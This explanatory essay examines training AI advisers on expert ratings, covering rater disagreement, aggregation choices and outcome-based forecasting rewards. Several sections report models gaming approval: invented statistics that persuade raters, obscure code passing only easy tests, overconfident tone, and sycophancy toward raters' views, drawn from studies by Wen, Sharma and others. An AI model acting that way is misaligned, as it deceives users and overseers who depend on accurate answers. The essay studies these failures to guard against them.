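Suppose each expert's rating has a random error of about one point, because she was tired or misread a sentence. Averaging the ratings of 16 such experts reduces the error to about a quarter of a point. But if half the experts rate an answer 5 and half rate it 1 because they disagree about what a good answer should do, the average is 3, and hiring a thousand more of them would make that average more precise without resolving the disagreement.

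Averaging also doesn't remove errors that raters share, such as the pessimism of Little's political scientists or lay raters' frequent failure to notice the endorsement in the study by Chi and colleagues. A shared error can even raise the ICC. If all the experts like long answers, they will agree more often, and the formula will count their shared preference as a real difference in quality.

The intelligence standards may contain errors like this. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that prominent insiders shaped these norms from their own common sense and that nobody systematically tested whether following them improves analysis. They suggest that some current practices may make analysis worse. Averaging fifteen raters' scores gives a consistent measure of how well a report meets the standards, but it can't show that the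 standards are good.

Replacing the panel with one AI judge removes the disagreement from the data but leaves the problem unsolved. Kiuchi and colleagues had four AI systems score each counselling session three times. The systems' ratings of overall quality were far more consistent across repeated runs (ICCs of 0.51 to 0.82) than the experts' ratings were with one another. But all four systems scored the sessions higher than the experts did, by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale. The AI judges tended to reward respectful wording and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts objected to premature advice and shallow attention to feelings.

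Some disagreements harm training less than the ICC suggests. The version Jafari and colleagues used counts a strict rater and a lenient one as disagreeing even if they rank the answers identically. Developers can avoid this by asking experts to choose between two answers, because a rater's strictness doesn't affect the choice.

In the boundaries column, C gave the same score to 92% of the answers. C's scores can't change the order of those 332 answers, so an average ranks them purely by the standards of A and B. Jafari and colleagues describe averages as a compromise that matches nobody's clinical view. Here, C was the strictest member of the panel but would have had almost no influence over which answers ranked higher, because a rater's influence on the ranking depends on how much her scores vary, not on how low they are.

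### Panels that agree more

Experts agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow enough. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, pairs of raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time when checking things like computed values, required fields and formatting. Softer skills are harder to judge. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who rated conversations about conflict resolution and project management reached only moderate agreement, even after several rounds of calibration.

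OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports how often experts agreed on work closer to everyday professional judgment. Professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation, such as legal documents or slide decks, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The professionals who supplied the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. The graders took more than an hour over each comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time.

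OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians after problems with GPT-4o. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations and judged that the new GPT-5 model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

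In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, physicians judge whether an answer meets a particular criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had two graders.

The table converts raw agreement to a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some conversions rest on assumptions. The GDPval figure is based on treating two people choosing at random as agreeing half the time. For the sensitive conversations, the result depends on how many answers were desirable, which OpenAI doesn't report. The last three rows are ICCs for a single rater, which are similar in scale to the other figures but not interchangeable with them.

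| What experts judged | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether work passes a factual check | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| Skill in difficult workplace conversations | – | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Which of two pieces of professional work is better | 71% | About 0.42 |
| Whether an answer to someone in distress is desirable, if half are | 71–77% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| The same, if 80% are desirable | 71–77% | 0.09 to 0.28 |
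| Whether a medical answer meets a criterion | 77.5% | About 0.36 |
| Quality of reasoning in intelligence reports | – | 0.37 |
| Eight qualities of answers about mental health | – | 0.27 |
| Five qualities of counselling sessions | – | 0.03 to 0.26 |

OpenAI's clinicians may therefore have agreed much better than Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, or hardly better at all. The raw percentages can't settle it.

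The founder's question most resembles the business cases in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026). Graders there marked answers against worked solutions, and only 46.7% of the pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other. The rubrics they wrote themselves averaged 10.7 items, and two rubrics for the same question typically differed by 3.6 items. The founder's panel would probably agree less, since her question has no worked solution.

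### Missing facts

Jafari and colleagues' explanation, that experts follow rival schools of thought, fits HealthBench less well. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, meaning that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians hardly changed the rate of disagreement.

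Missing information mattered more. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. The graders split in 13.2% of the conversations with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those where the medical evidence was truly ambiguous, and 28.0% of those where the user had left out relevant facts or phrased the question unclearly. One plausible reason is that physicians can agree that a good answer should acknowledge mixed evidence, but each of them fills in missing facts differently.

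This doesn't refute the psychiatrists' case, because the 2.4% measures only general strictness. A school that was strict about emergencies and relaxed about disclaimers might not show up. The labels for missing information also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and some of it may be plain inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

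Missing facts probably explain much of the experts' disagreement about the founder. If she writes only that she has an offer and can't decide, one expert may picture a woman of 34 with savings and another idea for a company, while a second pictures someone with a mortgage and a sick parent. Psychiatrist B described the same difficulty to Jafari and colleagues: "I might imagine a different person than you do." A developer can give all the raters the same detailed account of the founder and see how much of the disagreement goes away. But the deployed adviser won't have that account, so the developer should also reward it for asking about the missing facts.

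The developer can have the experts rate some of the same answers again a month later, which neither Jafari and colleagues nor the HealthBench physicians did. An expert whose scores vary is making random errors, and averaging will help. If an expert gives the same unpopular score twice and can explain it, she probably has a different standard, and the developer has to decide what to do about it.

### Training on a divided panel

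Suppose ten experts know all the facts and still disagree. Six put the founder's financial security first, and four put the company and its staff first. They rate three possible answers from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Each of the six | Each of the four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sell" | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| "Keep the company" | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| "Both choices have their merits" | 4 | 3 | 3.6 |

If the developer averages the scores, the third answer scores highest, although it is nobody's favourite. A model trained this way would tell the founder that selling offers security and keeping the company offers independence, and that only she can decide. That reply might be wise if it set out what the decision depends on, but it might also be empty, and the average doesn't distinguish the two.

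If the developer instead asks the experts to choose between pairs of answers, "Sell" beats each of the others by six votes to four. So the same expert opinions would produce a different adviser depending on how the developer collected them.

Training can also exaggerate the majority view. If the only choices are "Sell" and "Keep the company" and 60% of experts prefer selling, the Bradley–Terry formula gives "Sell" a reward 0.41 higher. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of "Sell" by e^(0.41/β), where β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. A model that started out recommending each option half the time would recommend selling 60% of the time if β is 1, but 98% if β is 0.1. The founder would then hear firm advice to sell, with no hint that four in ten experts preferred keeping the company.

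Developers can avoid this by keeping the whole spread of ratings and training the reward model to predict it. The adviser could then tell the founder that most of the experts would sell but a large minority wouldn't, and give the minority's reasons. Developers can check the size of the minority, though not the advice itself, so they could use a proper scoring rule to reward the adviser for stating that size accurately. With ten experts, however, a 60% share has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. The founder could also learn what the experts think and still not know what she should do.

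If a developer subtracts the spread from the average rating to penalise controversial answers, "Both choices have their merits" wins by a wider margin than before, and the adviser learns to be bland. Jafari and colleagues suggest using disagreement as a signal to act more cautiously or bring in a person, which makes more sense for someone in a suicidal crisis than for a founder with a lawyer and an accountant. The system would also have to recognise in advance which cases experts would disagree on. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict this from the length and wording of HealthBench cases. Given one case that split physicians and one that didn't, their best model picked the right one 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

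A third approach is to model each rater or school separately. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start, so that each rating can be labeled with it. They also point to jury learning, in which a model predicts how each rater would vote and the developer chooses whose votes to count. An adviser trained on the two schools separately could tell the founder, "If your family's security matters most, take the offer. If you would regret what happens to your staff, keep the company or negotiate protections for them first." This is close to what a good human adviser would say, and it leaves the choice of values to the founder, who has to live with the result.

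Modeling each school separately costs more, because each school needs enough raters to average out their errors. With one psychiatrist per outlook, a model of C's school would also learn C's quirks. This approach also risks sycophancy. A founder who has already decided to sell can pick the school that agrees with her, and the adviser will give her an expert-approved argument for selling. Whichever school she picks, the adviser should therefore still tell her if the buyer has closed the last three companies it bought.

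If the adviser doesn't ask the founder which school she prefers, the developer has to choose. Jafari and colleagues think this is manageable for a tool with one purpose, such as a crisis line, where the developer can favor clinicians whose outlook suits the work. They have no solution for a general chatbot, which can't tell whether its next user is curious or in danger. Imitating named experts or giving more weight to those with good forecasting records wouldn't settle the choice either, since skill at forecasting doesn't establish how much loyalty should count against money.

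Finally, the developer could train only on cases where the experts agree. If two experts each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of questions, and 94% of the answers they agree on will be correct. The developer loses about a third of her data, but the remaining ratings are much more accurate. However, this filter won't remove a mistake that both experts learned from the same textbook.

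An adviser trained this way would be reliable on how the tax authority will treat the sale and would warn the founder about dangerous payment terms. It would have learned nothing from the experts about whether to sell, but if she asked, it would still answer from habits it picked up earlier in training, perhaps including a tendency to agree with her. To prevent that, the developer would have to reward it for saying that experts disagree, which means putting some of the discarded cases back.

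Jafari and colleagues advise measuring reliability for each quality separately before choosing a method. In the founder's case, the experts would rate each part of an answer instead of the whole. The developer can then train on the experts' agreed verdicts about the tax, average their estimates of whether the largest customer will leave, and keep the two schools' ratings separate on whether loyalty to staff should outweigh the money. With only a single mark out of five, she would have to use one method for all three.

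## Does training on approval teach wisdom or its appearance?

Even an expert who rates each part of an answer separately may give a paragraph about taxes a high rating either because it is right or because it reads like the work of someone who is usually right. Training on these ratings rewards both qualities, and what the AI learns depends on how often each one led to the high rating.

### Choosing the best of a hundred answers

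Suppose an expert's rating is the sum of an answer's quality, meaning how good the advice is, and its appeal, meaning everything else that makes her like it. Across the model's answers, quality and appeal each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. They are independent, so an appealing answer is no more or less likely to give good advice. The model writes 100 answers to the founder's question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating.

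The highest of 100 draws from a normal curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the expert responded only to quality, the developer would gain 2.51 standard deviations of it. Otherwise part of the winner's lead is appeal, and the expected split follows the variances:

expected quality = rating × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of appeal)

Quality and rating are both distances from their averages here, measured in standard deviations of quality, as in the table. If the two variances that add up to the rating variance are equal, the ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The winner's rating is then 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 above average, and half of that, 1.77, is quality.

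| Variance of appeal | Gain in rating | Gain in quality | Gain in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of quality's | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| The same as quality's | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Four times quality's | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

The developer sees only how much the ratings rise. They would rise most with the panel most swayed by appealing advice, even though training on that panel's ratings improved the advice least.

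If hiring experts instead of ordinary users moves a developer from the middle row to the top row, quality rises by almost half a standard deviation. But experienced raters also respond to appeal, as the tournament forecasters did when they favored long explanations.

Reinforcement learning splits its gains between quality and appeal in the same proportions. If training penalizes drift from the original model with strength β, the optimal model's average quality rises by the variance of quality divided by β, and its average appeal rises by the variance of appeal divided by β. Halving β therefore doubles both gains.

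On these assumptions, optimising harder for ratings never makes the advice worse. With equal variances, the highest-rated of 10,000 answers is 2.72 standard deviations above average in quality, compared with 1.77 for the highest-rated of 100. Half of the improvement in ratings is illusory, but the founder still gets better advice. Over-optimisation, where ratings rise while quality stalls or falls, can happen only if at least one of the assumptions fails.

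### When harder training makes the advice worse

Answers' appeal to raters may have a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are rare but far more common than on a normal curve. Most answers might be about equally appealing, but occasionally one contains something raters find extremely persuasive, such as an invented statistic that seems to settle the matter.

Suppose the chance that an answer's appeal exceeds *a* points is 1/*a*², for any *a* above 1. The largest appeal is then typically about 12 among 100 answers and about 120 among 10,000, while the best quality rises only from 2.5 to 3.9. With 10,000 answers, appeal almost alone determines which one is rated highest. Choosing the higher-rated of two answers raises quality by about 0.4 standard deviations, but the gain falls to about 0.3 with 100 answers and 0.03 with 10,000, even as the winning rating keeps rising.

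An expert who rates answers from 1 to 5 can't score any answer above 5, which limits the damage a mistaken rating can do. The reward model's scores usually have no upper limit, and it may give very high scores to kinds of answers that no expert has seen.

Appeal can also displace quality. For example, a paragraph that reassures the founder may replace one about payment terms. Suppose each point of appeal removes k points of quality. An answer with appeal a that would otherwise have had quality q then has a real quality of q − ka and a rating of q + (1 − k)a. Choosing by rating lowers real quality whenever k(1 − k) times the variance of appeal exceeds the variance of q.

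If k is a half and the variances are equal, the top-rated of 100 answers is still 1.68 standard deviations above average in quality. But if the standard deviation of appeal is three times as large, the top-rated answer's rating is 4.52 above average while its real quality is 1.74 below average.

The product k(1 − k), where k is the quality lost for each point of appeal gained, is largest when k is a half. Appeal that barely lowers quality does little harm, and appeal that lowers quality by a full point for every point it adds can't raise the rating. The worst habits are in between, because they make the advice significantly worse but please the rater by more than enough to hide the damage.

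How much of this applies to expert raters depends on what appeals to them. Likely candidates are fluency, confidence and agreement with the rater.

### Fluency

The best-known experiment on fluency is a lecture that Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly described in 1973. They gave an actor an impressive false biography, called him Dr. Fox, and sent him to speak on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) describes the talk as an hour of double talk, contradictions, irrelevant jokes and meaningless references, followed by half an hour of discussion. Fox gave it three times to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. They found it clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense. According to *Reevaluating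 ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014), nine said they had read his publications.

These were well-educated professionals, but they didn't work in game theory. Expert raters, too, often have to judge material outside their field. The founder's lawyer knows about contracts, but the answer she rates may also discuss customer turnover and how sellers feel five years after the sale.

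The questions made it easy to praise Fox. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online discussion of the study, lists several, including whether he seemed interested in his subject and whether he presented his material in an interesting way. A lively actor deserves a yes to both questions. Some written comments hinted at confusion, including one that called the presentation "too intellectual".

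Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students. The students still rated Fox highly when the researchers dropped his grand introduction, reversed the wording of the questions, or warned them about the tendency to agree with any statement. A class that had studied game theory also rated him highly. But when asked whether they had learned anything, almost all the students said no. They had enjoyed the lecture without being fooled by it, which they could not have said on the original questionnaire. We don't know whether the 1973 professionals would have admitted the same, and they had more reason to save face.

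Lively delivery can also stop ratings from reflecting content. In a follow-up experiment summarized in Discover magazine, 207 students rated lectures and then took a 26-question test. Students gave higher ratings to lectures that covered more when the delivery was dull, but not when it was lively. This is worse than the worked model, in which appeal is added to quality but never hides it. However, students who saw the lively lectures also did better on the test, so some of what looks like mere appeal may help people learn.

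Academic readers may be drawn to something other than smooth delivery. Armstrong rewrote the concluding sections of four management papers to make them easier to read without changing the content, and also wrote harder versions of two of them. Thirty-two management professors, most of whom had refereed for journals, rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

The professors gave the easy versions about 3.3 on average and the originals about 4.1. The hardest versions scored slightly below the originals, so harder prose didn't always raise the rating. Armstrong calls this modest support for the Dr. Fox effect, since the sample was small and he did the rewriting himself. Still, training a model on those professors' ratings would have rewarded it for making its prose harder to read, while ordinary users' ratings might well have rewarded easier prose.

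### Confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much a confident tone affects ratings. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. One group of online workers scored the answers' overall quality, a second marked their errors, and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

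Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This is weak evidence on its own, because a more confident tone may be justified in better answers. The error counts are stronger evidence, as the workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the ordinary tone, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

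Asking about accuracy separately didn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. There was no reason to expect more false statements in these answers than in the others, but the workers still marked them down for factual errors. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then found fault with all of it. An expert who rates the tax advice, the forecast and the treatment of staff separately could likewise let one impression affect all three marks.

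The workers weren't professionals, and an expert who knows the facts should catch more errors whatever the tone. But she has less protection on the parts of an answer she can't check, such as how likely the founder is to regret selling.

People may also penalize an AI system for expressing uncertainty. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), people worked on breast cancer diagnoses with an AI system that was right about 80% of the time. When it displayed low confidence, they trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer. High confidence didn't significantly increase trust or agreement, but it was associated with slightly worse diagnoses. Low confidence should make people more careful, so their reaction was reasonable. But a developer who rewarded the system for agreement would train it to understate its uncertainty.

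Whether hedging helps depends on which answers the AI hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), one version of an AI assistant hedged every time it was wrong and only then. People accepted 34% of its wrong answers instead of 59%, and were hardly less receptive to its correct ones. Another version hedged based on its own estimate of its uncertainty, and got 13 of its 42 hedges wrong. When it hedged on a correct answer, people's average rating of the answer's correctness fell from 82 to 59.

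A model that can predict where it is likely to be wrong can hedge on those answers without losing much approval on its good ones. If it can't, its hedging also lowers approval of correct answers, and the easiest way to regain that approval is to stop hedging. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive an answer sounded and the model's internal certainty. Those models are now old, but a rater could have learned almost nothing from their tone about how certain they were.

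People don't always prefer overconfident answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people were more satisfied with well-judged expressions of uncertainty than with overconfidence, and also performed better. Experts might value a well-placed "I don't know" even more, but only if they could tell it was well placed, and nobody has the information to tell that for the founder's question.

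### Flattering an expert

Wen and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) as early evidence that people approve flawed answers that flatter them, and add that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. In the part of their work with human raters, Sharma and colleagues explicitly told the model to deceive the raters. That part therefore shows what a model can do when told to deceive people, and is weaker evidence about what ordinary training produces.

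An outside expert has little reason to care whether the AI adviser flatters the founder, but she does have reason to favor answers that fit her own theories. A lawyer who has warned clients for 20 years against tying part of the sale price to future profits will like an answer that gives the same warning, and may not ask whether it applies to this offer. The experts Tetlock studied were quicker to excuse their own failed forecasts than their rivals'. Experts are probably no more even-handed when they rate AI answers.

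Training can teach a model to favor its raters' language even if it has no information about who they are. Suppose most of a panel belongs to one school of thought and, when two answers are equally good, the panel picks the one in that school's language 70% of the time. Training can exaggerate this preference just as it can exaggerate a majority view. If β is 0.1, training would in theory multiply the odds of using that language by roughly 5,000.

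A model can also win approval from a panel that values open-mindedness by only appearing open-minded. If the panelists have read Tetlock and look for "foxes", who draw on many perspectives, the model can include counterarguments in every paragraph without letting any of them affect its recommendation.

This kind of sycophancy is harder to notice than the kind aimed at users. A stranger may recognise flattery when a chatbot tells a man that his wife is being unreasonable, but when an answer restates what every panel member believes, the panel judges it sound.

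An expert's rank may already influence models. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), clinicians of different seniority gave GPT-4o the right answer after it had made a wrong decision. The model changed its answer 36.4% of the time for a specialist who gave no supporting reason, 58.0% for a medical student who gave a valid clinical reason, and 89.8% for a specialist who gave the same kind of reason. Reasons mattered more than rank, which is encouraging, and giving some weight to rank is sensible because specialists are more often right. But every reason in this comparison was valid, so the results don't show how readily the model would accept a specialist's mistake.

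### Raters who approved wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary approval training makes a model more convincing to people without making it correct more often. Besides the programming task described earlier, they used questions about stories roughly 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with access to the story. They earned twice as much for a correct decision as for a wrong one.

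The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and the other imitated the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The table compares the models before and after training.

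| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. In the first row, the raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

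The reading raters used their full three minutes with both models, and the programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence. In one case, a made-up passage full of economic statistics persuaded a rater, who wrote that the "statement and statistics" supported the answer. The model's arguments for wrong answers also contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on a few tests of their own. One program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

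As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less, but on the reading task their explanations were often unconvincing, and raters tended to say they were unsure.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on these results but became suspicious of them, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the original code, the trained reading models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

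The code cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length, before passing it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. They had no way to check which answer was right, so training could reward only how convincing the argument sounded.

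Chandna and colleagues repeated the public-votes version with both models reading the whole story. They also switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Being right was now possible and also a good way to win approval, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.) In the original setup, accuracy had stayed at around 50%.

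Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because people who check AI answers often lack the time to read everything. That fairly describes many raters. But the original paper presented its setup as ordinary practice and didn't mention the cuts. Few developers would also choose to train a reading model on stories with the relevant part missing.

The correction also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human raters. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original it had fallen. They attribute the original decline entirely to the missing text, but this result suggests that the older model or the other changes mattered too.

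The programming result is more reliable because the model received most of the problem descriptions in full. The experiment's code truncated about a third of them, and it also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits.

The human results also hold, but they support a narrower conclusion. People under time pressure approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from models trained to sound convincing, even with the story available. The experiment no longer shows that ordinary approval training produces such models on reading questions. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in released products through users' ratings, as it did with GPT-4o.

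The faulty version of the reading task may be the more relevant one for questions of judgment. A developer can fix that task by supplying the rest of the story, but neither the adviser nor the expert can know what will happen to the founder's company. The expert is still better informed than a reward model that has never seen the text, because she knows how other sales have gone. Where part of the answer depends on facts that nobody has, though, she can judge that part only by how the argument sounds.

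### Leong's objections

In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, a prize-winning essay on the AI Impacts site, Leong argues that wisdom is especially ill-suited to training on ratings. Leong accepts that the method is powerful and easy to carry out, but worries that a powerful optimiser will exploit the difference between wisdom and what raters take for wisdom, and that this difference is unusually large.

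One reason is that wisdom, according to Leong, typically shows only across many different situations and over long periods. An expert who spends an hour on the founder's answer sees one piece of advice about one situation. She would notice if it were foolish, but she may not be able to tell steady good sense from a lucky phrase.

Raters also share assumptions with the advisers whose answers they rate. If the expert and the adviser both take for granted that a founder should want to be rich, neither will notice that the answer doesn't question this. Leong argues that people never consider such assumptions, so raters don't lower their marks because of them.

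Ambiguity is a further problem. Leong imagines one person rating a statement as wise because of how he expects others to understand it, while another reasonably takes it in a very unwise sense. Suppose the adviser tells the founder, "Don't sell out of fear." An accountant on the panel reads this as a warning not to accept a low price because of one bad quarter, and gives it a 5. The founder takes it to mean that only cowards sell, and turns down a good offer. Training on ratings favors sayings like this because each expert can interpret them in a way she finds sensible. Leong grants that vagueness sometimes helps, since a decision can still be wise if most of the wisdom came from the person making it.

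People asking questions about wisdom are also especially likely to reveal what they want to hear. The same founder might ask "Is it selfish to sell?" one evening and "Would I be mad to refuse?" on another, and the two questions invite different answers. If a developer uses many raters because no single one can be trusted, training may blend their views into something incoherent. Leong's example is that Warren Buffett may be wise about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual growth, but advice that suits one path may be foolish on the other.

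Leong would rather train models to imitate particular people who seem wise, partly because it is easier to check whether someone would say a thing than whether the thing is wise. Such a model could still fool its developer about what a person would say, but Leong considers that less dangerous than being fooled about what is true. The developer also has to decide whom to copy, and would rely on much the same impressions that make ratings unreliable. The essay reports no experiments, and Leong calls its assessments "hot-takes".

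### Clarifying and merely satisfying

Forethought has a similar worry about explanations. It thinks people are bad at judging in the moment whether an explanation has clarified something or merely satisfied them.

Suppose a founder asks an adviser whether to accept an offer for her company. The adviser tells her that she isn't really choosing between money and the company but deciding who she wants to be. She may find this insightful. The adviser could instead tell her that the offer is good if her largest customer leaves and poor if it stays, so she should try to find out which is likely before the deadline. This second answer gives her something to do that she hadn't planned to do. The first may have helped her too, but if she or an expert enjoyed reading it, that is only weak evidence that it did.

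Peer and Babad's students are a partial exception, because they could tell, when asked, that Dr. Fox had taught them nothing. But his whole lecture was nonsense. A training process that searches for satisfying explanations would find ones that are coherent, relevant and slightly wrong, and people who absorbed one would probably say they had learned a lot.

Forethought calls the resulting danger "epistemic misalignment", meaning that powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. It worries most about conceptual questions with very high stakes, such as whether digital minds are conscious, and less about forecasting, where events can correct the forecaster. Having an AI judge do the rating doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to make sure that the judge's own subtle errors shrink rather than grow with each round of training.

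Forethought thinks most tools can become fairly useful by relying on the sensible judgments that models already make, and that the lack of ground truth matters more when developers try to make the tools excellent. In the heavy-tailed version of the worked model, the useful gains similarly come from the first few comparisons. A developer could therefore train lightly on expert ratings and stop early, but it is hard to know when to stop because the ratings keep rising after the advice has stopped improving.

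## Can measured outcomes replace expert ratings?

Outcome-based training removes the rater whom a model could learn to please. When an AI adviser estimates for an investor how likely a coalition government is to fall, the developer can reward it with a Brier score, which compares the estimate with what happened, instead of an expert's rating. Fluent prose and a confident tone then don't raise its score. This training has produced clear gains in forecasting since 2025, but only on questions that events eventually settle.

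### Training on events

The developer collects questions about events and has the model forecast each one several times, using only information from before the event. Once the outcome is known, the developer scores the forecasts. The developer then adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind the better ones more likely, without anyone needing to know what good reasoning about coalitions looks like.

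In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. A later run added 100,000 questions written by software. The table gives results on 1,265 later questions, with the trained model combining seven forecasts for each. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Lower is better in both columns.

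| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market.

Waiting for events would make training slow, so researchers mostly use events that have already happened but that the model hasn't seen. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses questions made from about 248,000 news articles. One AI model wrote up to three questions per article, and another discarded those that the article didn't clearly answer. About 52,000 of the 745,000 questions remained. Most asked for a name or a place, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. A yes-or-no question would give a model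 that reasons badly a good chance of being right, and training would then reward the bad reasoning.

Chandak and colleagues' model became badly overconfident when they rewarded only correct answers. When they instead used only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under that score, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model gives p as its confidence. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.0025, hardly more than the zero for "Unknown". Adding one point for a correct answer raises that average to 0.0525, and the model still earns the most on average by stating the true probability. With this reward, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The final model had a better Brier score on 302 new questions than an OpenAI model 15 times its size.

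In both experiments the developers chose the evidence for the model. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find its own evidence by searching a dated news archive. The model forecast each event on several dates before the outcome, so 1,028 Polymarket events supplied 3,965 forecasting tasks. On events from March to May 2026, the outcome the model rated most likely came true 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training. Its Brier score, which adds up the errors for every possible outcome, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, so training more than tripled the model's advantage over an even guess. Ye and colleagues swapped evidence between the trained and untrained models and found that training had improved both the searching and the use of the evidence found.

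A developer can also train on questions that are still open. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained an agent that searched for evidence and received its reward when each question resolved. The paper reports that accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally rose over eight consecutive days of training.

### How an algorithm can spoil a proper score

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest probabilities if the training algorithm changes the scores. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with standard Group Relative Policy Optimization, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. For example, the model gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

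After subtracting the batch average from each forecast's score, the standard algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the batch's scores. Without that division, only 7.9% of forecasts were so extreme. (That version sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese in mid-sentence, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both.)

Ye and colleagues found that, in a large batch, the division is equivalent to training towards the wrong probability. This probability is each outcome's real chance divided by the spread of the scores when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the results add up to 1.

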